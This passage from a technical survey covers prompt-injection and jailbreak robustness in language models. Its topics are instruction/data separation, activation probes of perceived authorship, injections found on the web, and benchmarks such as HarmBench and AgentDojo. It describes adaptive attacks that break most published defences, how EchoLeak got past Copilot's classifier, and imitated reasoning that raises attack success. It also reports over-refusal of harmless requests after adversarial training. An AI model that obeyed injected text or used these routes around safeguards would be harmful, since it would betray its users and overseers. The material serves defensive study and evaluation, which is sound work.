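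| Model | No countermeasure | Best prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | not possible |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% / 79.2% | 89.5% / 83.2% | not possible |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5% / 67.8% | 52.6% / 62.3% | 95.5% / 50.0% |

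Phi-3 had the lowest score of the nine models, 13.3%. It answered about 87% of the probes it could answer as instructions even when they were only data. Gemma-2B had the highest score, but it answered few probes in either position. Within each family, the smaller or older model separated instructions from data better, perhaps because it struggled to do two tasks at once while a more capable model did both. Zverev and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

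Telling the model which part to obey helped GPT-4 greatly but did not help Gemma-7B, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. Fine-tuning raised separation in all seven open models but lowered utility in six of them, with Llama-2's falling from 83.3% to 16.5%. Utility here means following a second request when it appears in the part the model should obey, so these six models may partly have learned to ignore second requests wherever they appeared.

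The scores without a countermeasure probably make the models look worse than they were, because developers train chat models to answer what is in the user's message. But the probes were plain questions, with none of the tricks an attacker would add, so even a score of 95% is weak evidence of how a model would handle deliberate attacks. All nine models also date from 2024 or earlier.

*ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. It rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so that a word has one vector in an instruction and another in data. Models with this change got better separation scores even though their training included no special safety examples. The rotation gives the network a clearer signal of where each token came from, but this is still weaker protection than a parameterised query because the network has to learn to act on the signal.

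### How models infer who wrote a passage

Low separation could occur because a model correctly identifies a passage as tool output but obeys it anyway, or because it mistakes the passage for something the user wrote. To distinguish between these causes, Ye and colleagues examined the activations of four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in the markers of five roles (system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and its final answer) and trained a linear classifier to tell the role from the activation h at each token. Because the wording was the same in every role, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. The researchers call its estimate for the user role a token's "Userness":

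Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

They then took 200 real conversations and put the user's words inside the markers for tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, though it should have dropped to about zero if the markers determined it. The estimate for the tool role never exceeded 20%. These classifiers score text that sounds like a user's request much the same whether or not it carries a user's marker.

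Userness also predicts whether an agent will obey an injected command. The researchers had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different texts. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest. Texts that claimed to quote the user made up 24% of the 212, but all of the top 5% by Userness.

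This correlation doesn't prove that the confusion causes the failure, since persuasive surrounding text might increase both. A jailbreak experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave models harmful requests along with text that imitated the models' own reasoning and argued for compliance. Rewriting that text in another style, with the argument unchanged, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%, so style mattered more than the argument.

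Imitated reasoning also works against models that resist simpler injections. When a page contained only a fake user command to leak a file, the success rate was 0–2% on every model tested except gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, where it was 26%. Adding imitated reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had memorised what familiar attacks look like but had not learned to track where text comes from.

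That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. A linear classifier detects one pattern in the activations, and the marker's information may survive in another pattern that the models sometimes use. The study also did not examine the internals of the largest commercial models, but it does explain why a model can pass tests full of known injections and still fail when the wording changes.

### Instructions with no sign of malice

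Even a model that knew the source of every passage couldn't ignore all instructions in data, because users often want it to follow some of them. For example, a user might ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on a web page.

Zverev and colleagues give an example without an attacker. They set up Phi-3-medium as an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked for a summary. One email, from a colleague called Daniel, invited the recipient to a team event and asked for a confirmation by reply. The model sent the confirmation. Daniel's request was sincere and addressed to the human reader, so the email contained nothing suspicious. If the user had asked the agent to deal with Daniel's email, sending the reply would have been right. Whether an agent should follow an instruction in a text therefore depends on the user's request as well as the text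 itself.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines three classes of input by comparing the input with the higher-priority instruction it arrives under. The input may contain an instruction that tries to override the intended task, an instruction that fits the task, or no relevant instruction. The paper's example of a fitting instruction is one to simplify long sentences, which a grammar tool returns to a writing assistant. A detector that treats every instruction in tool output as an attack would stop the grammar tool from doing its job.

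Detectors that look for harmful content make the opposite mistake and miss injected instructions that are innocently worded. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three of them on such an instruction embedded in a document, where it would divert a model from its task. On a scale where 1 means a certain attack, they scored it 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. The first detector had scored the same instruction 0.523 when it stood alone, so the surrounding document hid most of what the detector had picked up. *PIShield* (2025), which proposes another detector, acknowledges that the line between benign and injected instructions is "often ambiguous".

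### Injections outside the laboratory

Ambiguity also makes it harder to count injections on the web. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. It first looked for phrases typical of injections, but most of the matches were harmless, and many of those were research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the matches by intent and by whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

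Some of the remaining injections were pranks, such as hidden text that changes an assistant's tone. Others were meant to add useful context to AI summaries, promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on a user's machine, although Google thought the deletion example it examined was unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute counts, so the rise could be from a very small base.

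Google did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, including the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. The security company Forcepoint published a similar search in the same week, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Both searches relied on known phrases and would miss unusual ones, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

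Other searches had similar results. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed injections on thousands of pages and found that most came from a fairly small set of templates. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined headers, the technical information that web servers send with a page. In 217 million responses, she found 7,959 sites with headers addressed to AI agents but only 30 injection attempts. Some injections attempt fraud. Help Net Security describes one from Forcepoint's search that specified a PayPal payment for agents to make. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

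People also hide injections in documents, usually for personal advantage. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a study that found hidden injections in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés, much as Liu and colleagues had imagined in 2023. It also describes a Connecticut plaintiff who was sanctioned for hiding a message to AI models in a court filing, in tiny white type.

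These counts cover attempts, and few of them show whether any model obeyed. The best-documented case of a complete attack on a commercial product is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how security researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated it. An outsider sends an employee an innocent-looking email containing instructions. When Copilot later reads that email as part of its work, it puts private data in its reply in a form that causes the employee's own software to send the data to the attacker, without anyone clicking anything.

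Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the email's wording got past it. Further steps avoided the safeguards against suspicious links and unapproved websites. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and attributes the leak to the assistant's access to many sources of data and its inability to tell its user's prompts from the text it had retrieved.

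## How is robustness to text edits measured?

Researchers measure how often a model obeys injections by attacking it themselves, because searches of the web for planted injections, such as Google's, only count them. A test needs a list of things the model should not do, at least one attack, a rule for deciding whether the attack worked, and a check that the model is still useful. The choice of attack matters most, and for years many developers tested their defences with attacks that were too weak.

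### Harmful requests

Early papers on automated jailbreaks each used their own test. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine set-ups, which rarely compared the same attacks. They built a shared test from 510 harmful behaviours: 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that refer to an accompanying document and 110 that refer to an image. They included the requests with a document or image because a search engine could hardly answer them, so a model that complies gives the user something new. Developers may tune their methods on 100 of the behaviours but not on the other 410.

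A test on HarmBench runs as follows:

1. The attack turns a behaviour into test cases, which are finished prompts.
2. The model answers each prompt with up to T tokens, with random sampling turned off.
3. A classifier compares each answer with the behaviour and decides whether the answer shows it.
4. The ASR is the share of answers that do.

Even changing T, the length of the answers, moved the ASR by up to 30% with the older judges, which looked for fixed phrases. Papers had used different values of T. Mazeika and colleagues set T to 512, then ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. They found that no attack worked on every model and no defence worked against every attack.

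In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) paired each of 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless one on the same topic to catch models that refuse everything. For example, one harmful behaviour is writing a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless partner is describing businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the topic. The researchers also publish the attack prompts and the models' answers so that others can check claimed results, and keep a public leaderboard.

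Unlike HarmBench, JailbreakBench does not standardise the attacks, because different defences may require different attacks. Researchers often compute prompts against an undefended model and then test them on the defended one. Chao and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate.

### Agent tasks

For prompt injection, the most widely used test is AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools that an agent can call. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger's account. Every user task in an environment meets every attacker goal there:

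40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases

The attacker's text goes where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an email or on a web page. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge.

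AgentDojo measures the share of user tasks solved without an attack (benign utility), the share solved under attack with no harmful side effects, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met (attack success rate, or ASR). The ASR is hard to interpret without benign utility. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because a weak model that tries to follow an injection often fails to carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request, to distinguish agents that ignore an injection from those that can't complete the task. By 2026 the benchmark had grown to more than 900 combinations of user and attacker tasks.

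The result also depends on which tasks the test includes. Against GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a message telling the agent to first do another task succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases but never with one travel goal that required two unrelated actions. Even a small change in wording, addressing the message to the wrong user, roughly halved its success rate, from 45.8% to 23.2%.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

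The AgentDojo benchmark comes with a few fixed attack texts, and a test that uses only these is a static evaluation. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a defence can easily stop any specific attack, and they intended other researchers to add attacks designed for each new defence. Many developers still reported results on the fixed texts alone, or ran a general attack method such as GCG without adapting it to their defence.

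Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. All the new attacks repeat the same loop of proposing texts, scoring how well they work against the defended system, and using the best to propose more. They differ in who or what proposes the texts.

- The gradient attack is GCG. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence, because they consider such attacks still unreliable on text.
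- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes a text, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. Training then adjusts the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. Each test case gets 32 such sessions.
- The search attack keeps a pool of candidates and has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the promising ones. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries.
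- The human attackers were over 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and shorter successful texts earned more points.

The table shows results for each family of defence and names the base model where a defence needs a separate one. A dash marks defences tested on benchmarks other than AgentDojo. For these, the comparison uses the rates in the original papers.

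| Family | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, on Meta SecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign 70B | 2% | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% |
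| Filtering | Protect AI, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
| Filtering | Model Armor, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON, on Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | – | bypassed in every case |

Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the input, and training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filters are separate classifiers for detecting attacks. The last family relies on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls from the two runs.

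Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not comparable across defences because the benchmarks and attacks differ, so the table can't show, for example, that PIGuard is better than Circuit Breakers. It does show that a defence's low score against static attacks is a poor predictor of its score against adaptive ones.

Some of the low static scores are due more to the model than to the defence. Spotlighting's 1% was measured on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained against injections, which scored 5% without Spotlighting in the same series of runs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%. GPT-5 Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, scored 0% on the static attack with no added defence, but the search attack broke it in 75% of cases.

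GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the success rates above 90%. The search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these figures, but did not test this. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack would necessarily fail in most of the chosen scenarios. So their result covers 12 defences of four kinds, not every possible design.

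PIGuard resists attacks, but the Gemini agent solved only 39% of the user tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Reporting only the attack success rate (ASR) would leave out this drop.

### People against automated search

The competition produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Both the people and the search attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while at least one person succeeded in each.

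The comparison favours the crowd, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the search ran only once and its results vary a lot between runs. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. This suggests that the crowd's advantage comes at least partly from the number and variety of people. A developer still can't conclude from a failed automated attack that nobody else would succeed.

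### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. A success rate that looks negligible in a table may therefore offer no protection against repeated attempts. In the competition's Spotlighting challenge, 0.4% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini at its lower reasoning setting. At that rate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 170 such attempts.

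The formula holds only if attempts are independent, though, and an ASR of 1% can arise in two ways. Every request might have a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, or 1% of requests might always succeed while the rest never do. After a hundred attempts each, about 63% of requests would have succeeded at least once in the first case, but still only 1% in the second. Evaluators have to try each request repeatedly to distinguish the two cases, because both give the same ASR with one attempt per request.

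Real attackers also learn from their failures. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark listed at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measures the effect of this by having one language model attack another for up to 15 rounds. The attacking model sees all earlier attempts and replies, while the defending model starts afresh each round, as if the attacker kept opening new chats. The 21 scenarios include protecting a password and judging a paper whose author has slipped in forged review scores. Three models attacked and defended in every combination, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests.

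| Defending model | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues report a slightly higher range for 15 rounds in their conference abstract, 8.3% to 19.0%. Either way, a test that stopped after the first round would have found almost no successes, and the success rate was still rising at round 15.

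Repetition alone might explain some of the increase. Fifteen independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, would give a 14% chance of at least one success, close to the figure for Gemini. Jain and colleagues checked this on three scenarios by hiding the earlier attempts from the attacking model. It then won none of 36 contests, against 13 of 36 with the history, so in these scenarios learning from failures mattered much more than having many tries. In another small experiment on three scenarios, the attack's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could also see the earlier rounds.

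They also replayed successful attacks unchanged. These worked again in 67% of trials against the model they were made for, but in only 12% against the other two models. Static evaluations usually reuse attacks developed on an earlier model, so a low attack success rate may mean only that the attacks were made for a different model.

### Averages and worst cases

When evaluators run several attacks, they have to combine the results. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if attack j breaks test case i and 0 if it fails, with N cases and k attacks:

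- average ASR = (1/Nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ
- worst-case ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

If two attacks each break half of the requests, their average attack success rate (ASR) is 50%. The worst-case ASR, which counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds, is 50% if they break the same half and 100% if they break opposite halves. Adding a third attack that never works lowers the average to 33%, although the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. A developer can therefore lower the average ASR, but not the worst-case ASR, by including weak attacks.

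Debenedetti and colleagues found that choosing the best of four injection wordings for each case raised the attack success rate (ASR) by another 10% over the strongest single wording. This worst-case ASR grows with the number of attacks tried, so figures from two papers are comparable only if they come from the same set of attacks.

An average over scenarios can hide just as much. In the contests of Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates. In a larger follow-up on the password scenario, with 60 contests per model, Opus failed 30 times, GPT-5.4 six times and Gemini three times. On the forged review scores, Gemini failed 26 times out of 60, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. Jain and colleagues chose these two scenarios for the follow-up because the gaps between models had looked large, and the gaps held up. For a company that wants to protect passwords, the password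 result matters much more than the overall rate.

### Errors by automatic judges

All of these rates depend on the judge being right. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 prompts and answers, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct label. The experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers counted as harmful | Harmful answers missed |
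|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The same answers would thus give very different success rates under different judges. For almost any model or attack, the rate would be low if Llama Guard judged the answers and high if a phrase search did. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) says the HarmBench classifier matches human judgement about as closely as GPT-4 does, but here it was 12 points behind GPT-4.

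Judges may do even worse on the output of real attacks, which is often garbled or evasive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under several attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four common judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. Combining the judges did not fix this, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

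The near-chance accuracy applies only to doubtful answers, because the researchers saved labelling effort by looking only at answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are most of the output and easy to classify. The paper's counts also imply that 22% of the labelled answers were harmful, but its stated share is 78%, so the direction of the error is clearer than its size.

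False alarms inflate measured success rates most when an attack makes many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to err. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, an attack that samples 1,000 harmless answers to a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Best-of-N, an attack that repeatedly samples answers while making small random changes to the prompt, used up to 10,000 tries per request in this study. The researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes by multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also found harmful. In the example they highlight, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. They advise collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

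Judges can also bias a comparison between defences. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case, a defence that uses the evaluator's own judge as its filter. It blocks whatever the judge would flag, so its measured attack success rate is 0% however much harmful text the judge misses. Attackers can also exploit the score. When Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against StruQ, it learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which earned a high score but showed nothing about the defence. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. AgentDojo's code-based checks avoid most of these problems, but they sometimes failed in the competition, and human judges had to settle appeals.

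### Attackers with limited budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and detailed knowledge of the defence, as is usual in computer security. They wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. One can object that real attackers have limits. Most injections found on the web are crude copies of known templates, and a filter that stops those has some value. Providers can also cut off a persistent attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

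The same experiments show roughly how much harder a defence makes an attack. The search needed a median of 13 queries for its first success against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting had almost no effect on this model, raising the median to 14, while PIGuard raised it to 46. These medians exclude the cases where the search never succeeded, which were 29% with PIGuard and none without a defence, so they understate PIGuard's effect.

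However, a program can easily send 46 queries, and the attacker may have to do this only once. The attacker can then send a successful injection to all users of a popular assistant, and Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that it will usually work again on the same model. Needing more queries hinders attackers most when each attempt is slow or exposes them, or when a successful text soon stops working. It hinders them less when they can test injections unnoticed on their own copy of the system.

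Nasr and colleagues accept part of the objection. They call detectors limited but useful, because detectors can block unsophisticated attacks. The disagreement is mostly about what a developer may claim. A low attack success rate (ASR) on a static set of attacks supports the claim that a defence stops known attacks by people who won't adapt them. To claim more, a developer would have to show how the attacker's success rate grows with the number of queries, and state what the attacker knew and could see.

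## How does adversarial training with continuous perturbations work?

Developers can also use adaptive attacks to improve a model. In adversarial training, a program attacks the current model, trains it to behave well under that attack, and then attacks the updated model. This is the standard defence for image classifiers, but it long looked impractical for language models because searching for an adversarial suffix is slow. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids the search by perturbing embeddings, which takes only a few gradient steps.

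### The min-max problem

Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, S(x) is the perturbation set, L measures how wrong the output is when the correct answer is y, and E averages over the training examples. The inner loop is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed input x′ that makes L largest. The outer loop then holds x′ fixed and adjusts the weights to make L smaller. The loops alternate throughout training because each change to the weights can stop the previous attack from working and make a new one possible.

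For language models, the inner loop usually targets a particular harmful answer. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y⁺ (a refusal) and a harmful answer y⁻. The attack makes y⁻ as probable as it can, and the weight update then makes y⁺ more probable and y⁻ less probable. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this training restricts what the model outputs, whereas adversarial training makes an image classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input.

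### The cost of searching over text

The inner loop takes little compute for images. According to Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, one to five gradient computations are enough for an attack, and even strong training schemes use fewer than ten per update.

A suffix attack needs far more evaluations of the model. GCG usually runs 500 steps, or about 256,000 evaluations, to find one 20-token suffix. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes per suffix on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, training that attacked eight requests from scratch at each of 500 updates would need over 1,300 GPU-hours for the attacks alone.

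In 2023 Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to avoid computing attacks during training by using attack prompts that people had already written. These prompts made up one in five training examples for LLaMA-1-7B, an early open model from Meta. GCG suffixes still succeeded in 96% of cases, the same rate as without the extra data. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers, it broke down and repeated a single token in reply to almost any prompt. The test was hard because the model answered about 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix. The experiment also lacked the inner loop, which would have computed attacks against the model as it trained.

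### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues made training on computed suffixes affordable in 2024 with R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). They keep a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training and improve these a little at a time. At each update, the program draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five GCG steps on each against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The loss adds three parts:

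- **Away:** −log(1 − f(y⁻ | x′)), which falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable.
- **Toward:** −log f(y⁺ | x′), which falls as a fixed refusal becomes more probable.
- **Utility:** the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations.

The full R2D2 training run took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the most resistant open models at the time. R2D2 helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewords the request.

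The resulting model also refused too many harmless requests. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave it 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful ones in its training data, and it answered 42.5%. For example, it refused a command to tell a story but would tell one if asked politely. The problem didn't show up on common benchmarks because they leave out the chat template, and the model refused mainly when the template was present.

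### CAT step by step

Xhonneux and colleagues kept R2D2's three-part loss but replaced the suffixes with perturbed embeddings. For a harmful request with tokens v₁, …, vₙ, one round of CAT works as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings E(v₁), …, E(vₙ) and add a vector δᵢ to each. Together these vectors form δ.
2. Compute how the log-probability of the harmful answer changes with δ, and take a step of size α that raises it: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(y⁻ | E(x) + δ)).
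3. Shorten any δᵢ that is longer than the permitted radius ε, so that ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Hold δ fixed and update the model's weights.

Step 2 uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes every coordinate of δ by the same amount, as in the one-step attack on images. The perturbation applies to the whole request and adds no tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter models, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of a token embedding.

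The weight update in step 5 minimises

−½ log f(y⁺ | E(x) + δ) + ½ log f(y⁻ | E(x) + δ) − log f(yᵤ | xᵤ)

averaged over the training data. The toward term is the one with y⁺, and for every request the safe answer is the same one-line apology. The away term, with y⁻, pushes the harmful answer down. The utility term uses ordinary requests xᵤ with good answers yᵤ, which make up seven of every eight examples.

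The away term has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. In early runs this term dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs for the toward and away losses. Once a loss falls below its cut-off, it counts for only a thousandth of its usual weight, so reducing it further barely lowers the total loss.

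### CAPO

Their second method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), needs no utility data. It uses the same attack but compares the model with its original version f₀. Let h be

h = log[ f(y⁺ | E(x) + δ) / f₀(y⁺ | x) ] − log[ f(y⁻ | E(x) + δ) / f₀(y⁻ | x) ]

The quantity h measures how much the model under attack has shifted towards refusal, relative to the original model without an attack. CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so the odds of refusing rather than answering should be e² (about 7.4) times the original odds. The loss rises again once h passes the target, so training does not keep pushing the model towards refusal. The original model always receives the unperturbed request. Training became unstable when the researchers perturbed its input too.

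### The original results

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 behaviours from HarmBench. They attacked the models with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves complete jailbreak prompts by recombining and mutating them. The table shows attack success rates before and after adversarial training, and the share of the 40 harmless commands that the model still answered.

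| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
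| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

They concluded from these results that robustness to continuous perturbations can carry over to attacks in real text. Two further experiments supported this. CAPO's training lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 52.5 points with the perturbations but by only 2.5 points without them, so the perturbations accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Among several Gemma variants, those that best resisted continuous perturbations also best resisted GCG, with a correlation of 0.99.

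The evidence that CAT protects against suffixes is much better than the evidence that it protects against rewordings. It did nothing against PAIR, a rewording attack, on Phi-3-mini, and on Mistral it stopped PAIR for only five of the 40 requests. Each request is worth 2.5 points, so small differences in the table mean little. The protection also ends at the radius, and the continuous attack broke every model when the researchers removed the limit on δ. Later work found more text attacks that such models don't withstand, and successors such as *MIXAT* train on text attacks as well.

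The models' answers to general questions also got worse. On MT-Bench, which scores such answers out of ten, Zephyr fell from 7.28 to 5.51 and Mistral from 6.74 to 5.81.

Training with CAT or CAPO takes far less computation than training with R2D2. R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes through the network to attack one example, compared with 20 for CAT or CAPO. For a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, which is 299 times CAPO's 553,000 and about 708 times CAT's 234,000. But they assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 steps, the factors would be about 75 and 177.

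Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retested CAT on 40 HarmBench requests. GCG succeeded on 15% of requests against the published CAT-trained Zephyr model and 22.5% against their own retrained copy, compared with 77.5% against the undefended model. CAT reduced attack success, but by less than the originally reported 5% success rate suggested.

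They also changed how training combines the examples. CAT averages the loss over all of them, so a few requests that remain easy to attack hardly affect the result. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with approximately

τ · log E[ exp(L/τ) ]

When τ is large, this is close to the ordinary average, and when it is small, the examples with the highest loss dominate. On Mistral, adding this to CAPO cut the average success rate over four kinds of test from 44.1% to 20.6%. Focusing on the hardest cases can also bring back over-refusal. One version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack in the test but answered only 65% of the harmless requests.

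### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in later layers, either as well as the embeddings or instead of them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a lower part f, which turns text into activations, and an upper part g, which turns those into an answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the resulting problem in one line:

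min over θ, max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y⁺) − L(g(f(x) + δ), y⁻)

The loss L is low when the model assigns high probability to an answer. The attack therefore makes the refusal less likely and the harmful answer more likely, and training does the opposite.

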